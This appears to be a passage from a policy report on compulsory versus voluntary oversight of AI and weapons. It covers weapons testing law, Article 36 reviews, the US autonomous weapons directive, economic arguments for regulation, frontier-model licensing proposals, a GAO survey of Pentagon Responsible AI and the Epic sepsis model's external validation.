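GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was more favourable. It examined 13 weapons and concluded that DOT&E's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely, mainly because the office was independent and could report directly to Congress. With the Apache Longbow attack helicopter, for example, DOT&E insisted that the Army also test a company flying the older model, which gave testers a baseline for judging the upgrade. In the tests, the older helicopters recorded 34 instances of fire on friendly forces and the new ones none.

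The armed services objected to the cost. Their test agencies told GAO that many of the extra tests were unnecessary, or unrealistic given their resources. In 1993 an advisory panel concluded that DOT&E was hindering efforts to streamline weapons buying, and in 1995 a House committee proposed repealing the office's charter. *Operational Test and Evaluation* (Pryor, 1995), a speech by a senator who had co-written the 1983 law, cited former defence secretary Dick Cheney's opinion that independent testing had saved more lives in the Gulf War than perhaps any other initiative. Neither man gave figures, so this is better evidence of support for the office than of lives saved. The charter survived, but staff cuts since 2025 have reduced the office's capacity for oversight, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

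### Shooting at the Bradley

A second dispute concerned the safety of the troops inside the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries an infantry squad into battle. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) explains that US forces often bought such systems with only computer estimates of the damage an enemy shell would do. In 1984 the Pentagon began a programme to fire real munitions at vehicles and aircraft loaded with fuel and ammunition, and testers soon disagreed about how to do it.

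Air Force Colonel James Burton, who monitored the Bradley tests for the programme, told Congress that the Army had chosen the exact spots to hit and guided the weapons to them on rails. He accepted those tests within their limits but also wanted shots under simulated combat conditions. According to Stars and Stripes (1986), an Army spokesman answered that the Army already knew random shots would blow the vehicle up. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle* said that GAO had also reported that the Army avoided shots that could directly penetrate the stored ammunition.

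The Army had a reasonable argument for choosing its shots, since test vehicles are expensive and a carefully aimed shot can reveal more about a particular piece of armour than a random one. But a tester who picks every shot can, even unintentionally, leave out the ones most likely to kill the crew. GAO considered it legitimate both to learn as much as possible from each shot and to seek an unbiased sample, but concluded that testers could not agree on a method until they had decided which mattered more. A developer of target-recognition software makes a similar choice when selecting test images.

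GAO concluded that the Bradley, as then designed, was highly vulnerable to anti-armour weapons. The findings came too late for most of the fleet. By the end of 1988, when the tests were due to finish, the Army would have bought 5,000 of a planned 6,882 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

Congress made live-fire testing compulsory for new systems in 1986. Under the U.S. Code, testers must load major vehicles and other systems designed to protect their users with the fuel and explosives they normally carry in combat, then fire at them with munitions the enemy is likely to use. The tests must focus mainly on potential casualties among the users. Testing must start early enough for designers to correct faults before production increases. The law also requires tests of whether major munitions and missiles destroy their targets.

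The Secretary may waive the full tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. In wartime the President may suspend the requirement. GAO pointed out that live-fire tests usually involve too few shots for reliable statistics. They had nevertheless produced several results that nobody had predicted and that computer models might have missed.

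### Legal review under Article 36

The test statutes protect the soldiers who use a weapon and the taxpayers who buy it, while legal review mainly concerns the people it is used against. Legal review is based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of victims of war. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but its defence department has had a policy of reviewing new weapons since 1974.

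A state's duty to review begins when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare". That phrase also covers equipment and tactics used in attacks. The duty applies to weapons the state buys as well as those it makes. A buyer should not rely on the seller's review alone, because the two states may have joined different treaties. A major modification to an old weapon can also require a new review.

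The reviewer must then determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The review covers only normal or expected use, since a soldier could misuse almost anything. The reviewer first checks whether a treaty that binds the state bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and then applies the general rules. A weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. Parties to the Protocol must also avoid weapons that they expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The review can end in approval, rejection or approval with conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon near towns.

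Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. In Britain, lawyers at a defence ministry research and doctrine centre review weapons, while Sweden uses a committee with members from several fields. No international inspector checks whether a review has taken place, and a state need not publish the result or show it to its allies. The review is mandatory, but the reviewer need not be independent, and normally only the state that wants the weapon examines it.

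Researchers have identified only about 20 states that review weapons systematically. Others may do so in secret, and a state that buys few weapons may see little need for a permanent procedure. But the gap between about 20 known systems and more than 170 parties suggests that many governments neglect the duty, and other states cannot easily find out which ones.

### Why learning systems strain a single review

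The lawfulness of a target-recognition drone depends partly on how well its software distinguishes tanks from ambulances, which can change with the weather, the terrain and the vehicles that civilians drive locally. A lawyer reviewing the drone therefore cannot assume that it will perform consistently, as they could with a newly manufactured rifle. To decide whether a force can direct the drone at military targets, the lawyer needs error rates from places like the intended battlefield, so the legal review depends on the quality of the operational testing.

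A second problem is that updates can change how a weapon behaves after its review. Engineers may retrain the software after the enemy adopts new camouflage, and the new version may recognise camouflaged tanks better but confuse more lorries with missile launchers. If the software keeps learning while in use, the version in the field may soon differ from the one the lawyers approved. A force can freeze the software between reviews, but this delays improvements. It can also repeat the review after every important change, but Article 36 does not define how much change makes a weapon "new".

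### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on this problem in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first version from 2012. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that a human supervises and can override also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

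CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that US policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief. The revised policy does neither as well. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

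Both kinds of weapon need realistic testing and a legal review. Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points, unless an exemption applies.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
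| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls and the training allow it |
| Control of failures | The weapon should keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Safety and security measures work, and staff will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, including against enemy action, and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
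| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

An approved weapon needs a new review at both points if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This only partly addresses the problem of learning systems, because the department still has to judge whether a change is substantial, and a series of small updates might never trigger a review even if together they changed the weapon considerably.

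Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is a supervised system that defends a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, by engaging objects such as missiles during sudden or massed attacks. The second is a supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and the third is a weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. These exemptions are understandable, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But the first would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode, and the 2003 deaths show how dangerous a mistake by a defensive system can be.

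Whether the drone needs senior review depends on how its operator uses it. If the software marks a vehicle and a person must select that vehicle before the drone attacks, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it also has a mode in which it selects vehicles itself, it needs both approvals. Commanders need specific approval to switch a weapon to such a mode in the field.

Any of the four officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

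Outsiders cannot tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had granted waivers. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was then under formal assessment. Congress has since required the department to report on its approval and deployment of such weapons, and to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

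The text on the department's website is still the January 2023 version, with no sign of a revision in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### AI that only suggests targets

Much military AI does not fire weapons. For example, a headquarters program may search satellite images and intercepted messages, then give officers a ranked list of places to attack. An officer approves a target, and a separate aircraft or missile strikes it. An error in the program can have the same result as an autonomous drone choosing the wrong building.

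Software that helps operators choose targets may fall outside several rules on testing and review. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon can find, track and rank potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator makes the selection, so it needs no senior review. The directive, including its rules on testing, does not cover a program that is not part of a weapon system. The statute on operational testing covers major acquisition programmes, and software may be too small a purchase to qualify. Article 36 might apply, since a state could treat the program as a means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about when such a tool qualifies, and each state decides for itself.

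The lighter treatment, like the US exclusion for clinical decision-support software, rests on the assumption that a trained person will catch the computer's mistakes. But the FDA withholds that exclusion when decisions are urgent, and Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent test of whether a targeting officer has enough time. An officer who must approve dozens of suggestions an hour may not have time to check the images behind each one, yet the directive still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous.

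At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Press coverage has connected the debate with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the US military operation there earlier that year. That connection does not establish that an AI system selected or suggested the school, and without proof of what the software did, the strike is not evidence of an AI error.

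### Britain's wider rule and the UN talks

British policy covers more of these tools. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, from autonomous vehicles to decision-support and office software. Its first part requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of its projects. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. A program that ranks targets therefore needs an assessment even if nobody classifies it as a weapon. Like the US directive, JSP 936 is a rule the ministry set for itself, and it applies in addition to the Article 36 review.

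International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Since 2014, states have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Draft texts would ban systems that cannot comply with the law of war and would limit others. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

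Many governments want to go further. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. The UN secretary-general had already urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. At the end of 2024, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. The law of war still applies to these weapons, but each state reviews its own.

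## What are the arguments for making independent review compulsory?

Lawmakers required checks on medical devices and weapons in response to disasters, but a disaster alone does not show that checks should be compulsory. Hospitals want sepsis tools that work, armies want weapons that hit the right targets, and their makers want to keep their customers. Anyone arguing for compulsory review therefore has to explain why these parties would check too little if the law left the choice to them, or why the decision should not be theirs alone.

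### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the sepsis tools on sale are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $20,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good tool costs $70,000 a year to develop, test and support, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Hospitals then expect only poor tools and pay no more than $20,000.

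Akerlof's main example was used cars, whose faults the buyer soon discovers. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and a sepsis tool is close to being one. When a patient dies after the software raised no alert, doctors cannot tell from that one case whether a better tool would have caught the infection in time. Measuring the error rate requires comparing thousands of patients. The argument is that if customers' experience does not drive out bad products, someone independent has to measure quality before sale.

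Testing by the maker would not be enough, because the maker has a reason to hide poor results. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* describes this case and proposes that an AI regulator repeat a sample of each developer's experiments without revealing which ones it has chosen.

The best reply is that buyers' difficulty in judging quality justifies giving them more information, but not banning products that come without it. Akerlof listed guarantees and brand names among the remedies, alongside licensing. A law could require makers to publish test results and let hospitals decide whether to buy. A large hospital group can also try a tool on its own records before buying. A small hospital without statisticians would find it harder to judge the published results or test the tool itself.

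Armed forces are better placed than hospitals to assess the AI they buy, since they have their own testers and can require trials in their contracts. But information about a system's performance tends to get lost within the buying organisation, because the officials running a programme have the conflict of interest that led Congress to create DOT&E. This supports having an independent tester within government more than a regulator of manufacturers.

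### Competition between sellers

Suppose two companies sell similar sepsis tools, and each must decide whether to pay for a thorough independent test. Testing delays the launch, and the company that launches first wins customers. If both skip the test, failures discourage hospitals from buying any sepsis tool. The table shows profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
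|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A skips** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B tests, company A earns 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 4 each, though each would have earned 5 if both had tested. A promise to test doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

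Skipping testing earns a company 2 more than testing does, whatever the other company does, so a binding rule with a certain penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that skip, the fine must exceed 4. A regulator can also ban the sale of untested tools, so that a company that skips testing earns nothing. Both companies then test, and each earns 1 more than it would without the rule.

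Companies in this position might welcome regulation. According to *Certified Safe*, OpenAI head Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements for AI. But an established company may also favour licensing because it keeps newcomers out, so such statements are weak evidence for the model.

The argument fails if buyers can see quality, because hospitals would then pay more for the tested tool and avoid the other. Suppose a company that tests alone earns 6 and its rival 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Company A then earns 5 rather than 3 by testing if B tests, and 6 rather than 4 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both test without any rule. Shavell notes more generally that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives makers the right incentives even without liability. A voluntary safety label could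 have the same effect if hospitals trusted it and acted on it.

Even when buyers can judge a system's quality, their judgement protects only the people whose safety they value. An army might know how often a drone mistakes civilian cars for military ones and still choose the cheaper model, because civilians bear most of the harm. Competition between contractors creates less pressure to hurry in defence, since one powerful customer can demand the same tests from every bidder. But rivalry between states creates a similar pressure, and no domestic rule can bind the rival state.

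### When lawsuits are a weak threat

Companies that expected to pay for all the harm they caused would have good reason to test without being told to. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or regulation can control a risk better. The table applies them to AI.

| Condition | Regulation is the better choice when | Hospital software | Weapons |
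|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The authority understands the risk better than the company | Mixed: makers know their code, while the FDA sees many products | Mixed: contractors know their code, while the military knows the battlefield |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the company's assets | A problem with start-ups, less so with insured hospital groups | The state can pay, but a small contractor may not be able to |
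| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims often do not sue | Families may not know that software played a part | Immunity and distance stop most civilian victims |
| Administrative costs | Checking every product costs less than handling lawsuits | Depends on how many products are harmless | Realistic tests are expensive, but so are failed programmes |

The conditions on payment and lawsuits follow from Shavell's simple mathematical model, in which a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. A company that always pays for the harm chooses the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*, which is also the total expected cost to society. If it expects to pay less than *h*, it spends too little on care.

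For example, suppose an accident would do $50 million of harm, the company has $10 million in assets, and victims win compensation in one case out of four. An accident would then cost the company $2.5 million on average. A $1 million test that cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only $250,000. Courts could in principle correct for victims who never sue by multiplying damages by four, but this company could still pay no more than $10 million.

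Lawsuits are weakest as a check on weapons. The US government keeps its immunity from claims arising out of combat in wartime, so a person injured in a strike generally cannot sue the armed forces. Contractors have a narrower defence, which dates from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the military contract required. Under the resulting test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), federal law blocks a design-defect claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

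*Hencely* limited contractors' protection from lawsuits. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a contractor at a US base in Afghanistan, killed five people with a suicide bomb. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as instructed. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that an injured soldier's claim against Fluor could proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. The court also noted that under *Boyle* contractors can generally be sued over stock products and over features that the specifications did not mention. A company that sells the military an off-the-shelf image-recognition model may therefore have less protection than one that builds to a detailed specification, though the case did not involve software.

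Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to respond to the ruling by reconsidering risk and contract pricing, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit influences them. A foreign civilian would still struggle to sue, since the evidence may be secret and the victim may not know which company's software was involved. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that a jury might judge commanders' wartime decisions. If he is right that courts should stay out of such decisions, the case for checking weapons before use is stronger.

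An opponent of compulsory review can answer that liability is weak because the law makes it so. Shavell lists other remedies for injurers who cannot pay, such as requiring a minimum level of assets or holding a second party responsible. A legislature could, for instance, make hospitals liable for their suppliers' software. That is a realistic alternative in medicine, but it would do little for people abroad who cannot sue in a US court.

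### When approval blocks the lawsuit

Compulsory review can also weaken liability. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a man was permanently injured when a heart catheter burst during a procedure to widen an artery. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the catheter's premarket approval barred the suit. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that approval can block, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labelling. A patient can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's own requirements.

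The rule for 510(k) clearance is different. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed patients' claims over the design and labelling of a device that reached the market by that route. It later explained the distinction by saying that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008). Bayesian Health's sepsis tool has 510(k) clearance, which would not generally protect the company from a suit over a missed case. A class III device faces the most thorough review, and its maker gets the most protection from patients' claims.

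*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) defends this exchange. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an undeserved penalty discourages companies from developing useful products. If a regulator examines the risk beforehand and sets a standard, society may gain by reducing the penalties for companies that meet it, or sometimes by removing their liability entirely. This argument depends on the quality of the review, because a patient injured by a flaw that the regulator missed may have no remedy.

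The Dalkon Shield gave lawmakers reason to doubt that lawsuits were enough. Thousands of claims followed the injuries it caused, and many people took this as proof that courts could not manage dangerous devices, according to the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. But in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), regulation also falls short, because the regulator has imperfect information, while liability falls short because some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Each can partly make up for the other's weakness, unless regulatory approval removes liability.

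### Harm that cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied the decision whether to develop a piece of wild land. They found that when a decision is irreversible and better information will arrive later, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital choosing whether to adopt a new tool. Suppose the tool has a 60% chance of saving ten lives in its first year and a 40% chance of causing ten deaths. Using it immediately would save a net two lives on average. A short study would show whether the tool is good or bad, but the delay would reduce the number of lives a good tool saves to eight. Waiting would then save 4.8 lives on average (60% of eight), because the hospital would never use a bad tool. But if staff could spot a bad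 tool and switch it off after one death, immediate use would save 5.6 lives on average, more than waiting would.

The case for compulsory review depends largely on how quickly users would notice a failure. Hospitals can switch off software in minutes, but they may run a poor sepsis tool for years before anyone measures its effect. A wrongful military strike is usually more visible, but nobody can undo the first one.

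Waiting for a review is valuable only if the review reveals something, and some failures appear only in real use. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die while a good tool is under review and soldiers may die for lack of a weapon that works. Whether waiting prevents more harm than it causes depends on how good the system is and how long the review takes. Even where waiting is wise, a sensible hospital might wait without a legal duty. Supporters of compulsion therefore also need a reason to think that decision-makers will rush, for example because they face competition or because other people bear the harm.

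### Evidence that others can use for free

Test results are useful to people who did not pay for them. Suppose a study of a sepsis tool would cost $200,000 and save each of ten hospitals $50,000 in wasted purchases and staff time. The total benefit is $500,000, but no single hospital gains enough to pay for the study. Makers face a similar problem, because the first company to win approval for a new type of tool gives its rivals a predicate, as Prenosis did for Bayesian Health. If each party waits for someone else to pay, nobody produces the evidence, so the law should require makers to produce it.

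Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how compulsory review affects companies' testing in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* reports their view that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than a company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to run more tests.

Governments could pay for the studies instead, as they already do for much medical research. Requiring developers to produce evidence also doesn't require them to publish it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator keep developers' commercial information secret and use what it learns to judge later applications. That would help the regulator but not a hospital comparing two products. In defence, the government usually pays for the tests anyway and may classify the results, so this argument adds little to the case for compulsory review of weapons.

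### People who cannot refuse

Another argument, based on rights rather than incentives, is that nobody should expose other people to a serious risk without their agreement or, where agreement is impossible, without a justification from someone who answers to them. Patients must normally give informed consent to join a drug trial, but they usually hear nothing when their hospital switches on a new sepsis alarm. A public regulator can decide on their behalf whether the risk is acceptable, which neither the alarm's maker nor the hospital can do impartially.

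A critic could reply that review replaces patients' consent without obtaining it, since patients do not choose the regulator's standard either, and some would prefer an unreviewed tool to none. The argument also needs a threshold of risk. Hospitals use a lot of equipment that patients never hear about, and without a threshold even beds and thermometers would require review.

The argument has more moral force when applied to weapons, but existing institutions are poorly suited to act on it. A civilian beneath a drone has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from it. Yet the official who reviews the drone works for the state that wants to use it, and the civilian often lives in another country and cannot vote that government out. The argument therefore favours an international reviewer, which no treaty provides. It works better for the soldiers who use the weapon. They cannot refuse it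 either, but their own legislature can insist on a test, as Congress did after the dispute over the Bradley fighting vehicle.

### The case for leaving oversight voluntary

Defenders of voluntary oversight may accept that untested systems are dangerous but doubt that the state should judge them, because developers know their systems best and regulators struggle to hire people with comparable expertise. About 15% of Americans work in government but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI do, according to *Certified Safe*, while the service that certifies US aircraft employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. *Certified Safe* responds that an AI regulator would handle only a few projects a year and would learn from confidential results across the industry. The caseload may be that small for the largest AI models, but the FDA reviews far more AI-enabled devices.

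Rules can also become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI then in force or in draft relied on the assumption that models improve mainly through ever larger "pretraining", the first and longest stage of training. Events had already undermined that assumption. Many proposals, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that models at one proposed threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, could be matched in capability for $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then want both to raise the threshold to limit its workload and to lower it to catch dangerous models that need less computation.

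Companies can revise a voluntary standard without waiting for a legislature, but a law needs revising less often if it sets a general duty rather than detailed rules. The duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of a device's safety and effectiveness has been in force since 1976, while the FDA has changed its guidance on decision-support software twice this year.

Established companies can also gain an advantage from review. A large company can spread the cost of an application over many sales and afford specialists who know what the regulator wants. *Certified Safe* cites research suggesting that companies with many products tend to get faster approvals and face a lighter burden of proof. It considers the problem easy to solve with subsidies, partly because so few companies build the largest models. Medical software has many small makers, so subsidies would cost more and the damage to competition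 could be greater.

An official approval may also make users less careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a sepsis tool catches 60% of cases and watchful nurses catch 80% of the rest, for a total of 92%. A compulsory review then pushes the maker to raise the tool's rate to 70%, but the nurses trust the approved tool more and catch only half of what it misses. The total falls to 85%, although the tool has improved. Nurses may trust a company's marketing just as much, but a reviewer who tests only the software would not notice the change.

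Compulsory review is also costly, because regulators must examine harmless products along with harmful ones. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators usually check compliance whether or not harm has occurred. Courts examine a company's level of care only after an accident, which makes negligence law cheaper to enforce.

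Some proposals would keep outside checks without requiring a state licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer, and would offer those developers some protection from lawsuits as a reason to take part. Without such an incentive, voluntary oversight relies on informed buyers, concern for reputation and fear of lawsuits, all of which may be weak for the reasons above. Evidence is needed to establish how often companies keep voluntary commitments.

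### Proposals to license advanced AI models

Most academic proposals for approval regulation of AI concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rather than tools built for hospitals or armies. *Certified Safe* proposes a detailed scheme based on aircraft certification. A federal agency would have to authorise any training run above a set amount of computation. During training, the agency and the developer would agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. Agency staff with full access to the model would then repeat some of the experiments. If the model met every requirement, the developer would receive a licence stating how the model may be used.

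*Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but lists 13 challenges to it, five of which it calls "deep", meaning that the regulation could not work without much more research. One is that a company might secretly use an unapproved model, perhaps only internally. Two others are that nobody has a complete list of what a safe model must do, or reliable experiments to show that a model does each of those things. The remaining two are the shifting computation threshold and the risk that delays would make the United States lose its lead in AI.

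Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval regulation, applied simply, would suit frontier models badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are too unfamiliar for anyone to estimate their probability, and several companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model. But they also give a reason not to leave everything to the agencies that oversee particular uses. *Certified Safe* cites them in noting that those agencies lack the access to models they would need to assess safety reliably.

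*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing government approval in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need permission, as they already do for rocket launches. One legal objection is that licensing a language model would restrict free speech under the US Constitution. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if the Constitution protects such models, an approval process would give developers enough procedural safeguards.

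All these schemes require a decision about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unresolved problem how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Regulators have an easier task when a tool has a narrow purpose. The FDA could require makers of sepsis software to report how many cases it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, because everyone agrees on what the software is for.

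## What happens when oversight is only recommended?

The best evidence on voluntary oversight concerns the organisations that use AI, not the companies that make it. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of military projects covered by the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidelines. In medicine, since 2023 a national survey of US hospitals has covered whether they test predictive software on their own patients. In both cases, respondents could have skipped the checks without penalty.

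### The Pentagon's Responsible AI memo

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo with six tenets for AI projects, which call for, among other things, department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that its staff should carry it out.

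GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, lists the ten parts as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to June to August 2025 and is the source for most of the answers below.

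| Question | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Will someone monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does your guidance set up oversight bodies? | Nine had done this or begun to |
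| Does your guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had done this or begun to |

The first answer is easy to misread because the guidelines encourage teams to look for risks. The six offices that found some were doing what the department had asked, and the other four may have had safer systems or may not have looked. The second answer is more worrying, although the two news reports word it differently. NPR reports that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them. A project could fit EconoTimes's description without contradicting any tenet if nobody had written the tenets into its specification. Testers would then have had no agreed standard of responsible use against which to judge the system.

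The ten projects make up less than 3% of the 378 the department had counted, and officials thought the true total was higher. GAO warned that the results do not show how common these gaps are across the department. The respondents were also describing their own projects, some of them at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, so the survey shows partial compliance.

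The offices responsible for the guidelines were in worse condition. A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four of the ten components said that during that time they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. In February 2026, the division in charge of the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, which Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished.

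Some teams could not have fully followed the guidance even if they had wanted to. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps replied that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force replied that its contractors' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

A binding instruction would have changed what happens when a reviewer is missing, although it would not by itself have filled the vacant posts or opened the contractors' models to review. Under a memo, the project continues without the review, whereas a rule that forbids fielding without a signature delays the project until someone signs. The delay gives managers a reason to demand more reviewers or a waiver, so the rule's effect depends on how easily they can get a waiver.

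New leaders can also easily redirect guidance. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy, which came after the survey, redefined Responsible AI to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the post under the official in charge of research and engineering. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

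### The first Epic sepsis model

The best-known case in medicine is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals adopted widely before outside researchers had tested it on a large scale. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic's own studies at three sites had found values between 0.76 and 0.83.

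In 2021 outside researchers published a test of the Epic sepsis model on hospital patients that found an AUROC of 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses this result to illustrate how a model can fail on a population other than the one its developers studied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

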